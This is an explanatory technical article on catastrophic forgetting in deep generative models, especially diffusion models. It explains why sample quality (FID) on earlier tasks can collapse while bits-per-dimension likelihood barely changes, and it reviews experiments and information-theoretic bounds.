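# Catastrophic forgetting in deep generative models: why sample quality on earlier tasks can collapse while likelihood barely moves

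## Generative models, training in sequence, and the two kinds of score

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. Researchers first observed it in small networks that gave answers, where it is easy to recognise because the old answers become wrong. Deep generative models, the many-layered networks that produce images, text and sound, also forget, but the damage is harder to detect. These models both assign probability to real examples and produce new ones. In small diffusion models of images, the ability to produce an earlier task's images can collapse while the probability the model assigns to those images hardly changes, so someone who tracks only the probability can miss the collapse.

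### Scoring data and drawing samples

A generative model describes the probability distribution behind a set of examples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. Scoring a picture means computing how probable it is under the model, and sampling means using the model to turn random numbers into a picture. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would do both perfectly, but real models only approximate it, and their errors can harm one use much more than the other.

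Some families support only one of these uses. *Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Seff, Beatson and colleagues, 2017) separates models that estimate the likelihood explicitly from models that only simulate the data. *Tutorial 11* of the UvA DL Notebooks, a University of Amsterdam course text, makes finer distinctions. Normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, give the probability density itself. Variational autoencoders, which compress each item into a short code and rebuild it, give a lower bound on the density. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network called the discriminator, give samples but no likelihood. Diffusion models give both samples and a bound, which makes them useful for comparing the two scores.

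### Likelihood, bits per dimension and the variational bound

The likelihood of a held-out item is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to it. For an image with thousands of pixel values this number is extremely small, so researchers take its logarithm and average over a test set. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

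*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains that the negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average number of bits a lossless compressor would need per item if its code were optimal for the model. A model that fits the data better would therefore compress it into a smaller file.

Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while many generative models describe a density over continuous values. Such a model can earn an arbitrarily high score, even on test data, by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel before scoring. The model's probability for a whole-number image is its density integrated over the unit-sized cell for that image. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-density on the noisy data cannot exceed the log-likelihood computed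 from these probabilities, so narrow spikes can no longer raise the score without limit.

Image papers mostly report bits per dimension (BPD), the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by D, the number of values in one item. Lower is better. To get back to nats per item:

nats = BPD × D × ln 2

A 28 × 28 greyscale digit has D = 784. A 32 × 32 colour image has D = 3,072, since each pixel carries three values. For the colour image, a BPD of 3.75 is 11,520 bits, or about 7,985 nats, per image, and a difference of 0.01 BPD is about 21 nats. Dividing by D makes scores comparable across image sizes, but it also makes large differences in total log-likelihood look small.

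For many models the exact likelihood is out of reach. A model with hidden variables z gives p(x) as an integral over every value z could take, which nobody can compute for a large network. The way round is to pick a tractable distribution q(z | x) over the hidden variables and use the inequality

log p(x) ≥ average over q of [ log p(x, z) − log q(z | x) ]

The right-hand side is the variational bound. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) from q to the model's true distribution of z given x. Because BPD flips the sign, a lower bound on log-likelihood becomes an upper bound on BPD, which papers mark with "≤". If the bound on old data worsens after later training, the change can therefore reflect a lower likelihood, a wider gap, or both, and the two cannot be distinguished from the bound alone.

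### How a diffusion model trains and samples

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image x_0 and a sequence of timesteps t from 1 to T, with T = 1,000. At each step a small noise variance beta_t enters; Ho and colleagues raise it in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Write abar_t for the product of all the factors (1 − beta) up to step t. Then the noisy image at any timestep is available in one jump:

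x_t = sqrt(abar_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − abar_t) eps

where eps is random Gaussian noise of the same shape as the image. As t grows, abar_t shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero. Working it out from that schedule, at timestep 50 the image keeps about 98.5% of its scale and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, so a person would see a slightly grainy picture. At timestep 700 the image is down to about 8% of its scale, under noise of nearly full strength. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), abar_t / (1 − abar_t), falls from about 33 to about 0.007 between those two points. "Early" timesteps are the ones with little noise and "late" ones are almost pure noise, which is the reverse of the order in which sampling visits them.

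Training repeats a short loop. Draw an image from the data, a timestep at random and a fresh eps; form x_t; give x_t and t to the network; and ask it to predict eps. The loss is the squared error

|| eps − eps_net(x_t, t) ||²

and gradient descent reduces it. One network with one set of parameters handles all thousand noise levels.

This modest-looking loss has a close tie to likelihood. The noisy versions x_1 to x_T play the part of the hidden variables z, and the noising process, which has nothing to learn, plays the part of q. The variational bound then splits into a sum with one term per timestep, plus an end term that is constant during training. Apart from the last cleaning step, which needs separate treatment because it must yield whole-number pixels, each term is the squared error above times a weight:

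beta_t² / ( 2 sigma_t² (1 − beta_t)(1 − abar_t) )

where sigma_t² is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds back at step t. Ho and colleagues found that dropping the weight gave better pictures. With their schedule, the unweighted loss puts less emphasis on the early timesteps, where the job is only to remove a trace of noise, and leaves the network to concentrate on the harder ones. The usual training loss and the reported BPD therefore add up the same errors in different proportions.

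Sampling starts from pure noise x_T and walks down to x_0. At each step the sampler asks the network for its noise estimate, subtracts a scaled part of it, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise z:

x_(t−1) = [ x_t − beta_t / sqrt(1 − abar_t) × eps_net(x_t, t) ] / sqrt(1 − beta_t) + sigma_t z

The final step adds no noise. Ho and colleagues found that large-scale features appeared first and details last in the model's successive predictions of the finished image.

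A thousand network passes per image is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put the cost of 50,000 small colour images at around 20 hours on one consumer graphics card. Their fix, DDIM, needs no retraining. The training loss depends only on how x_t relates to x_0, and on nothing about the path between timesteps, so a sampler may skip most of them. DDIM first solves the noising formula for the clean image,

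x0_hat = [ x_t − sqrt(1 − abar_t) eps_net(x_t, t) ] / sqrt(abar_t)

and then puts noise back to any lower level s, reusing the network's own estimate:

x_s = sqrt(abar_s) x0_hat + sqrt(1 − abar_s) eps_net(x_t, t)

With no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise fixes the finished image. (Readers who go to the DDIM paper should know that its alpha_t is what Ho and colleagues, and the formulas here, call abar_t.)

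### Fréchet Inception Distance

The common score for the quality of generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They ran real images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a pretrained image classifier, and kept the activations of its last pooling layer, which reflect what a picture contains more than its exact pixels. FID treats each set of activations as a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance matrix, and adds the squared distance between the means to a term that grows as the covariances differ. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. A model gets a high FID if its images are blurry, or if they are sharp but show the wrong things or too few things. FID has weaknesses, some of which are a particular problem for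 measuring forgetting.

FID depends on the sampling settings and the real images used as a reference, as well as on the network. Song and colleagues used DDIM to sample one model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and got an FID of 4.04 with 1,000 steps, 4.16 with 100, 6.84 with 20 and 13.36 with 10. Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for their best CIFAR-10 model against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Anyone comparing a model before and after further training should keep the sampler, step count and reference images fixed, because the effect of changing them could be mistaken for forgetting.

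The same paper gives an early sign that the two kinds of score can diverge even when a model is trained on only one task. Trained on the full variational bound, the CIFAR-10 model reached a BPD of at most 3.70 and an FID of 13.51. With the weights dropped, the BPD bound worsened slightly to 3.75, while the FID improved to 3.17.

### Tasks in sequence, and what forgetting means

All of this assumes that the training data arrive together and well mixed, but often they do not. Here, a task is one data distribution in a training sequence. In *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models*, for example, Zając, Deja and colleagues (2023) divide ten image classes into five tasks of two classes each. Sequential finetuning means training on each task in turn, starting from the previous task's final parameters, with no measures to preserve what the model learned earlier. The loss during task 2 is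 computed only on task 2's data, so nothing in it prevents gradient descent from making changes that improve the model on the new data and ruin it on the old.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it had them all right, then on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. Ratcliff found much the same in 1990 in networks of various types. Both studies attributed the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise. Work on remedies concentrated on classifiers for a long time. In 2017 Seff and colleagues trained a GAN on the digits 1 and 2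 and then on 3 alone, and its 1s deformed into skinny 3s. *Memory Replay GANs* (2018) addressed the problem by mixing the generator's own earlier samples into later training. Zając and colleagues studied the problem in diffusion models, and *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) surveys it across language models, multimodal models, robot-control models and diffusion models. Scale and better architectures have not eliminated the weakness, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

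Even in the early work, the measured amount of forgetting depended on the test. The two founding papers counted an old item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg (described by French) retrained the network on the old items and measured how long relearning took. Networks that had completely failed the strict test often relearned the items very quickly, though later studies found that some forgetting was more severe.

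### The average score and the forgetting score

To put numbers on a sequence of N tasks, write m_(i,j) for the value of some metric m on task i after training on task j. The metric can be FID or BPD. Zając and colleagues use two summaries:

average m = (1/N) × sum over i of m_(i,N)

m-forgetting = (1/N) × sum over i of [ m_(i,N) − m_(i,i) ]

The average score measures how well the final model does across all tasks. The forgetting score compares the model's result on each task at the end of the sequence with its result just after learning that task. FID and BPD both fall as a model improves, so a positive forgetting score means the model got worse.

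Here is a three-task example. The numbers are made up.

| Made-up values | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID on task 1 | 6 | 40 | 70 |
| FID on task 2 | – | 8 | 50 |
| FID on task 3 | – | – | 7 |
| BPD on task 1 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| BPD on task 2 | – | 2.10 | 2.16 |
| BPD on task 3 | – | – | 2.05 |

The averages in the last column are (70 + 50 + 7) / 3 = 42.3 for FID and (2.09 + 2.16 + 2.05) / 3 = 2.10 for BPD. Forgetting is each task's last entry minus its first, averaged over the tasks. This gives (64 + 42 + 0) / 3 = 35.3 for FID and (0.09 + 0.06 + 0) / 3 = 0.05 for BPD. If the items are 28 × 28 greyscale images, the BPD figure equals 0.05 × 784 × 0.693, or about 27 nats per image.

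The last task always adds a zero to those sums because no training follows it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) leaves this zero out of the count and divides by the number of tasks minus one, which would turn the 35.3 into 53. Guo and colleagues do the same, but they write their formulas for accuracy, where higher is better, so a negative "backward transfer" indicates forgetting. Their separate "forgetting measure" starts from the best score a task ever had instead of its score just after learning. Published forgetting figures can be compared only after checking which of these conventions they follow.

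A model can also get a low forgetting score because it learned a task badly in the first place. Suppose the model in the example had an FID of 50 on task 2 from the start. FID-forgetting would drop from 35.3 to 21.3, but the average would stay at 42.3 and the final model's images would be no better.

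## A test that measures likelihood and samples after every task

Zając and colleagues measured both FID and BPD on the same diffusion models as they learned a series of tasks. Their 2023 experiment is small, but it is the most direct evidence that the two scores can indicate different amounts of forgetting, and its design is simple enough to copy.

### The design

Zając and colleagues used MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothes, shoes and bags. On each dataset, they trained a single diffusion model on the five two-class tasks in order, using the hyperparameters of Ho and colleagues and 20,000 gradient steps per task. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

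The network also received the task number as an input during training and evaluation, so the experimenters could request images from a particular task. Without this input, anyone evaluating task 1 has to generate images from all the tasks and then sort them.

Besides sequential finetuning, Zając and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the earlier tasks. An L2 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the parameters move away from their earlier values. Experience replay keeps a few real examples of each earlier task, here 200, and mixes them into later training. Generative replay does the same with images sampled from a frozen copy of the earlier model. Both kinds of replay use the loss

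total loss = loss on the new task + c × loss on the earlier examples

where c sets how much the earlier examples count. Zając and colleagues report experience replay with c = 1 ("equal-weight" below) and with c = 0.01, and generative replay with c = 1, which did best in their search over values.

Running the same test on another model means pausing after each task j and evaluating tasks 1 to j. For each of these tasks, the test computes BPD on held-out images with the task's number as input, then draws samples with the same number and computes their FID against real images of that task alone. Five tasks give 15 values of each metric. The average and forgetting scores need only nine of them (five from the end of the sequence and four from just after each earlier task was learned), but the other six show when the model forgot a task. Computing the intermediate values later requires saved checkpoints,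 so the model is worth saving after every task.

### The results

The tables give means and standard errors over the ten seeds. Lower is better in every column.

| MNIST | Average FID | FID forgetting | Average BPD | BPD forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 61.97 ± 0.69 | 55.59 ± 0.76 | 2.13 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| L2 penalty | 46.02 ± 0.72 | 13.11 ± 0.68 | 1.95 ± 0.00 | −0.01 ± 0.01 |
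| Experience replay, c = 1 | 15.56 ± 0.21 | 10.62 ± 0.19 | 2.64 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Experience replay, c = 0.01 | 6.37 ± 0.27 | 1.00 ± 0.29 | 1.92 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Generative replay, c = 1 | 10.36 ± 0.53 | 5.35 ± 0.46 | 1.99 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.00 |

| Fashion-MNIST | Average FID | FID forgetting | Average BPD | BPD forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 107.53 ± 0.70 | 94.57 ± 0.76 | 3.62 ± 0.01 | 0.28 ± 0.00 |
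| L2 penalty | 95.46 ± 1.82 | −1.76 ± 0.64 | 3.54 ± 0.00 | −0.01 ± 0.00 |
| Experience replay, c = 1 | 31.34 ± 0.53 | 19.28 ± 0.40 | 4.04 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| Experience replay, c = 0.01 | 18.27 ± 0.86 | 5.36 ± 0.99 | 3.31 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 |
| Generative replay, c = 1 | 31.61 ± 2.41 | 19.60 ± 1.89 | 3.36 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |

Finetuning forgets more than equal-weight experience replay by FID but less by BPD, so someone choosing between the two methods on BPD alone would pick finetuning. On MNIST, finetuning forgets about five times as much as replay by FID (55.59 against 10.62), while replay forgets about seven times as much as finetuning by BPD (0.72 against 0.10). On Fashion-MNIST, forgetting by FID is 94.57 for finetuning and 19.28 for replay, and by BPD it is 0.28 for finetuning and 0.77 for replay. These gaps are many times the standard errors, so the choice of seed does not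 explain them.

The samples show that BPD is a misleading measure of forgetting here. When Zając and colleagues gave the finetuned model an earlier task's number at the end of training, it produced only images resembling the last task's classes. The equal-weight replay model still produced plausible images of the requested task. Yet the finetuned model had much better BPD on task 1 throughout the later training. Zając and colleagues attribute this to the low-noise timesteps, which dominate BPD and which finetuning hardly damages. They attribute the replay model's poor BPD to overfitting on its 200 stored images per task.

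The two scores partly agree. Experience replay with c = 0.01 has the best average on both metrics and both datasets, and finetuning is worse than generative replay in all eight comparisons. The scores disagree mostly about equal-weight replay, which has the worst BPD in both tables but produces far better samples than finetuning or the L2 penalty. So BPD gives some information about forgetting, but ranking methods by BPD can put a model that has stopped producing the old data above one that still produces it.

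### Reading the average and the forgetting score together

The printed forgetting scores average over all five tasks, including the last, whose forgetting is zero. The mean over the four earlier tasks is therefore 5/4 of the printed figure. For finetuning, this corrected mean is 69.5 by FID and about 0.125 by BPD on MNIST, and 118.2 and 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST. The correction multiplies every method's score by the same factor, so the rankings don't change. The corrected mean still combines tasks with different histories, since four tasks followed task 1 and only one followed task 4.

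The L2 penalty's results are harder to interpret. Its forgetting is close to zero in three of the four columns, and its FID forgetting on Fashion-MNIST is negative, which suggests that the model improved on old tasks. But its average FID there is 95.46, not far from finetuning's 107.53. Zając and colleagues explain that the penalty restricts learning as well as forgetting.

The tables contain enough to check this. Because both summaries divide by the same number of tasks, subtracting the forgetting score from the average leaves the mean score just after each task was learned:

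average m − m-forgetting = (1/N) × sum over i of m_(i,i)

| Mean score just after learning (derived) | MNIST FID | MNIST BPD | Fashion-MNIST FID | Fashion-MNIST BPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 6.4 | 2.03 | 13.0 | 3.34 |
| L2 penalty | 32.9 | 1.96 | 97.2 | 3.55 |
| Experience replay, c = 1 | 4.9 | 1.92 | 12.1 | 3.27 |
| Experience replay, c = 0.01 | 5.4 | 1.92 | 12.9 | 3.28 |
| Generative replay, c = 1 | 5.0 | 1.93 | 12.0 | 3.28 |

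On Fashion-MNIST, every method except L2 has a mean FID of 12 or 13 on a task it has just finished. L2's mean is 97, and that includes task 1, when there were no earlier parameters to stay close to. If L2 learned task 1 about as well as finetuning did, its FID on the other four tasks averaged about 118 immediately after training on them. That is nearly as bad as the finetuned model's FID on the four tasks it had forgotten, which works out to about 131.

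The BPD columns show little sign of this. On MNIST, the L2 model has a slightly better BPD than the finetuned one just after learning (1.96 against 2.03), although its FID is five times as high. Its final average BPD is also better than that of generative replay (1.95 against 1.99), although its average FID is more than four times as high. A model can therefore score well on BPD when it has failed to learn a task, as well as when it has forgotten one.

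*FoCL* (2020), a paper on continual learning for generative models, argues that overall measures such as FID and test likelihood mix up how well a method prevents forgetting with how good the underlying generative model is. It therefore measures forgetting with a difference score much like that of Zając and colleagues.

An average alone also doesn't show when the damage happened. Liu, Ji and Chen (2025), in *How can Diffusion Models Evolve into Continual Generators?*, also split MNIST into five tasks and got an average FID of 105.34 with L2 regularization, against 4.99 for a model trained on all the data together. They report averages during and at the end of the sequence but no separate forgetting score, so the 105.34 could come from tasks the model forgot or from tasks it never learned.

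### Limits of the experiment

The images are tiny and greyscale, and each task contains only two classes. The five rows of results cover a small part of the available methods, and the L2 penalty was tested at only one strength, so a weaker penalty might have struck a better balance. All the models are diffusion models with essentially one set of hyperparameters. The experiment does not test whether the same reversal would occur in large text-to-image models or other families of generative models.

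FID is also an awkward choice for digits, because the classifier behind it was trained on photographs and its features may not reflect what makes a 3 look like a 3. The paper gives neither the sampler's settings nor the number of images used to compute each FID. These problems hardly threaten the main finding, because the gap between finetuning and replay is very large and the loss of the earlier classes is obvious in the samples. But they are a good reason to ignore small differences, such as 31.34 against 31.61 for the two kinds of equal-weight replay on Fashion-MNIST.

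The samples show what the finetuned model produces on request, but not whether it has lost the earlier ability entirely. After task 1, the model never again received task number 1 as an input during training, so nothing kept that input tied to the right images. Some of the ability may remain in the parameters and return quickly with a little retraining, as it often did in the small networks that Hetherington and Seidenberg studied.

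### Later experiments that score only the samples

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also found a collapse in sample quality, using the same division into five two-class tasks and the same forgetting formula as Zając and colleagues. The batch size and number of passes over the data imply about 18,750 gradient steps per task on MNIST, close to the 20,000 used by Zając and colleagues. Plain finetuning gave an FID forgetting of 93.7 on MNIST, 88.0 on Fashion-MNIST and 72.5 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is much higher than the 55.59 reported by Zając and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable because Wang, Gupta and colleagues used a different network, gave it class labels instead of task numbers, and padded the image borders. The paper reports no likelihood, so it is unclear whether BPD would have revealed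 the damage.

The same baseline shows that a low forgetting score can mislead even without the L2 penalty. Wang, Gupta and colleagues finetuned a model on 20 tasks of 50 classes each, from a version of the photograph collection ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Its forgetting of 67.9 is the lowest of their four finetuning results, but its final FID of 265.9 is by far the worst. If that final FID is an average over tasks, as elsewhere in the paper, the mean FID just after learning each task was about 198. A model trained on all the classes together had an FID of 11.7. Most of the harm was already present when each task ended, so the forgetting score doesn't include it.

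Finetuning also damages samples on a longer sequence of colour images. Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, divided 500 ImageNet classes into ten tasks and found that finetuning gave an average FID of 86.2 and a forgetting score of 50.4. Their measurements of task 1 during later training are a good argument for testing after every task. Task 1 consisted mainly of animals, as did tasks 2 and 3, and animals appeared again in tasks 7 and 8. During each of those four later tasks, the finetuned model's FID on task 1 came back to within 30% of its original value after at most 50 gradient steps, but it never did so during the other five.

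Wang, Gupta and MacLellan attribute these recoveries to similarity between tasks, not to resistance to forgetting. That seems right, and it means the result of a single test at the end of the sequence depends partly on which task came last. If the last task was animals, the model will appear to remember earlier animal tasks.

*GUIDE* (2024) describes a diffusion model that learned one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. After the second stage, FID on the first half rose from 9 to 26. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, went from 65 to 67. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 55 to 37. The generated images were about as realistic as before but covered less of the original data. This is a much milder failure than the complete replacement of task 1 on MNIST.

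### A later study that reports loss and samples together

The closest thing to a replication is *Lifelong Learning of Video Diffusion Models From a Single Video Stream* (2024), for which Yoo, He and colleagues trained diffusion models on a million consecutive video frames without dividing them into tasks. Each model receives the first half of a short clip and must generate the second half. The paper reports both the denoising loss and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), a counterpart of FID for video. One model trained on the stream in order with no replay, another trained in order with replay of stored clips, and an offline model saw the same stream in random order.

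These are the results for their U-Net, a common type of image network, on frames from the training stream:

| Video stream | Offline: loss, FVD | Replay: loss, FVD | No replay: loss, FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls with drifting colours | 0.000065, 5.8 | 0.000074, 5.0 | 0.0224, 357.4 |
| 3D maze | 0.005, 34.2 | 0.006, 41.2 | 0.009, 130.6 |
| Dashcam drive | 0.029, 15.3 | 0.030, 17.0 | 0.041, 322.8 |
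| Minecraft play | 0.034, 59.7 | 0.034, 62.9 | 0.047, 239.5 |

Training without replay is worst on both scores in every row, so these results do not show the reversal that Zając and colleagues found between finetuning and replay. On the bouncing balls, the forgetting is clearly visible in the loss, which is more than 300 times that of the offline model.

The results on real footage are more like the earlier result. On held-out parts of the dashcam drive, the model trained without replay has a loss of 0.029, about 12% higher than the offline model's 0.026, but its FVD is 183.4, about ten times the offline model's 17.9. Someone who looked only at the loss could easily conclude that the model was just slightly weaker. The replay effect also appears faintly on the bouncing balls, where the replay model has a higher loss than the offline model (0.000074 against 0.000065) but a slightly better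 FVD on the training stream. This comparison uses two training runs per method, while the rest of the table uses one.

This is a partial replication at most. Yoo and colleagues report the unweighted denoising loss, which puts more emphasis on high-noise timesteps than BPD does, so it should be more sensitive to damage there. They also compare separate models at the end of training instead of one model before and after a new task, so the gaps can reflect poor learning as well as forgetting. Their models are also given half a clip of real frames, which is much more help than an image model gets when it starts from pure noise. The models trained without replay lost the earlier ball colours and structures such as bridges, but they still produced sensible motion.

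Researchers sometimes have only the loss to judge a model by. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) covers diffusion models that replay a robot's past observations, each a list of 39 numbers for object positions, rotations and the state of the gripper. People can't judge these lists by eye as they can pictures, so the study estimates lost generation quality from how much the average diffusion loss on old tasks has changed since the model first learned them. The MNIST results give reason to distrust that estimate whether the change is small or large, because the finetuned model lost its earlier digits with little change in BPD and the equal-weight replay model kept them despite a much larger change.

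## What a small change in likelihood can conceal

In the MNIST experiment of Zając and colleagues, finetuning removed the earlier digits from the model's samples while BPD rose by only 0.10. Any model that assigns probabilities to data, not just a diffusion model, can lose nearly all of its old samples while its log-likelihood falls by a few nats per item.

### How little it costs to stop producing old data

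Let p be a model that has learned the old data well. Suppose that further training turns it into a mixture. With probability w the new model draws a sample from p, and otherwise it draws from some other distribution r, which could be the new task or pure static:

p_new(x) = w p(x) + (1 − w) r(x)

The second term cannot be negative, so p_new(x) is at least w p(x) for every item x. Taking logarithms gives

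log p_new(x) ≥ log p(x) − ln(1/w)

The log-likelihood of the old data therefore falls by at most ln(1/w). Theis and colleagues, who credit this argument to van den Oord and Dambre, work it through for w = 0.01. The model then produces junk 99% of the time, yet the log-likelihood of each image falls by at most 4.61 nats, while the log-likelihoods of different CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands of nats.

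The cost in nats depends only on w, and BPD then divides it by the number of values in the item:

| Old share of samples, w | Largest cost in nats | In BPD, D = 784 | In BPD, D = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| 1/10 | 2.30 | 0.0042 | 0.0011 |
| 1/100 | 4.61 | 0.0085 | 0.0022 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.025 | 0.0065 |

Most papers report BPD to two decimal places. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a model could go from generating only old-task images to generating one per million samples while its BPD on the old task rose by less than 0.01. The 50,000 samples in a typical FID test would then contain, on average, 0.05 old-task images.

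If a model receives no task labels, the first task's share of its samples should fall as it learns more tasks. After five equally large tasks, each should account for a fifth of the samples, which lowers the first task's log-likelihood by up to ln 5, or 1.6 nats, per image. Zając and colleagues gave their models the task number as an input, so for these models w is the share of old images among samples requested with the old task's number, and it should stay near one.

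### What would guarantee old samples

Conversely, we can ask how good the likelihood must be to guarantee that old samples appear. Let P be the distribution of the old data, Q the model's distribution, and A the set of items that anyone would recognise as old. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average, over old data, of the log of the ratio of P's density to Q's.

Now sort every item into "old" or "other" and forget the rest. Discarding detail can never make two distributions easier to tell apart, a fact called the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, apply to exactly this kind of two-way sorting. Old data always land in A, while the model's samples land there with probability Q(A). The divergence between those two yes-or-no distributions is ln(1/Q(A)), so

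Q(A) ≥ exp(−KL(old data || model))

The divergence alone cannot give a stronger guarantee, because the two sides are equal when the old data have the same distribution as the model's samples that fall in A.

The guarantee weakens if A leaves out some of the real old data. Rearranging an inequality from the same paper gives Q(A) ≥ exp(−(KL + ln 2) / P(A)), where P(A) is the share of old data that A includes. With a divergence of 2.3 nats, the guaranteed minimum for Q(A) falls from 10% when A includes all the old data to 3.6% when it includes 90%.

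Guaranteeing that at least 10% of samples are old thus takes a divergence below 2.3 nats, which is 0.004 BPD for a 28 × 28 greyscale image and 0.001 for a small colour photograph. A likelihood test cannot establish this. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, set out,

average log-likelihood = −KL(data || model) − entropy of the data

and the entropy of a set of images is unknown and hard to estimate. Testing the same data before and after further training cancels the entropy, but it yields only the increase in the divergence. The starting divergence remains unknown.

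That starting value is probably large. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured 2.64 BPD on CIFAR-10 for VDM, a diffusion model built for high likelihood, in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*. A table in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) lists 2.35 for W-PCDM, a cascade of diffusion models. The entropy is the same for both models and divergence can't be negative, so VDM's divergence must be at least the gap of 0.29 BPD, or about 620 nats per image, if its measured score is close to the exact one. A guaranteed share of exp(−620) is practically zero, even though VDM has forgotten nothing.

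Using a bound in place of the likelihood adds further error. Esfandiari and colleagues scored their VDM twice, getting 2.66 bits per dimension from the variational bound and 2.64 from a tighter method. That difference is about 43 nats per image, many times the 2.3 nats that the guarantee allows. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers* that the gap between bound and likelihood generally can't be computed and varies between models.

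Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that the divergence can be estimated when the data come from a teacher network whose probabilities are available. A saved copy of the earlier model could serve as that teacher, which would partly solve the problem. For models with exact likelihoods, one can draw samples from the saved copy, average the difference between its log-probabilities and the new model's, and use that average in the bound. The guarantee would then cover whatever the earlier model produced, including its mistakes. For diffusion models, subtracting one variational bound from another would not give a valid estimate.

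### What 0.10 BPD amounts to

Zając and colleagues do not state the size of the images they fed to the network. Assuming the standard 28 × 28 pixels, their rise of 0.10 BPD is

0.10 × 784 × ln 2 ≈ 54 nats per image

and exp(−54) is roughly 10 to the minus 24. By the mixture bound, a model could lose this much likelihood while its chance of producing an old digit fell from near certainty to about one in 10²⁴. If the images were padded to 32 × 32, the figure would be 71 nats and the permitted share would be smaller still. Leaving out the last task raises the 0.10 to 0.125 BPD, or 68 nats.

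Likelihood seems to barely move partly because of the units. Dividing 54 nats by 784 gives a number below 0.1, which looks small beside a baseline of about 2.03 BPD, or 1,100 nats per image. The loss is 5% of that baseline, but the percentage is a poor measure of how far the model has moved, because part of the 1,100 nats is the entropy of the digits themselves, which no model can remove.

The average can also hide how the loss is spread. A mean loss of 54 nats could come from every image losing 54, or from one image in ten losing 540 while the others lose nothing. In the second case, the model might still produce most of the old data. Chen and colleagues point out that, in language models, the divergence is the mean of a log-ratio, while the chance of ever sampling a good answer depends on the ratio's tail. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the tail could get worse even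 as the divergence kept improving. Saving each test image's score requires no extra computation and lets researchers check the spread.

### Whether trained networks do anything like this

The mixture bound proves that a model can lose old samples with little loss of likelihood. But gradient descent does not build a mixture with a tiny weight on the old model, and a network that loses old samples could lose far more likelihood than the bound requires. Research on detecting unfamiliar data provides evidence that real networks assign high likelihood to things they never produce.

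Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained normalizing flows and diffusion models on Fashion-MNIST and then scored MNIST digits. The models gave the digits higher likelihoods than the clothing images they had trained on, yet never generated digits. Kamkari and colleagues explain that a region's probability equals its density times its volume. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they occupy a very thin region of the space of all images, and a model can assign that region a high density but a negligible total probability.

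Their toy example has two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The main cloud has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third. The second has width σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it holds a tiny share δ of the probability. The density at the centre of the second cloud is higher than at the centre of the main cloud whenever ε is less than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in ten million, it is ten times higher, yet only one sample in a million comes from the second cloud.

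Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the same puzzle through entropy. Digits have less entropy than pictures of clothes, so their average log-likelihood can be high even when the KL divergence between their distribution and the model's is very large. They add that poor fit may also contribute. If no image could belong to both datasets, a perfect model of clothes would assign digits zero probability, but trained models assign them some.

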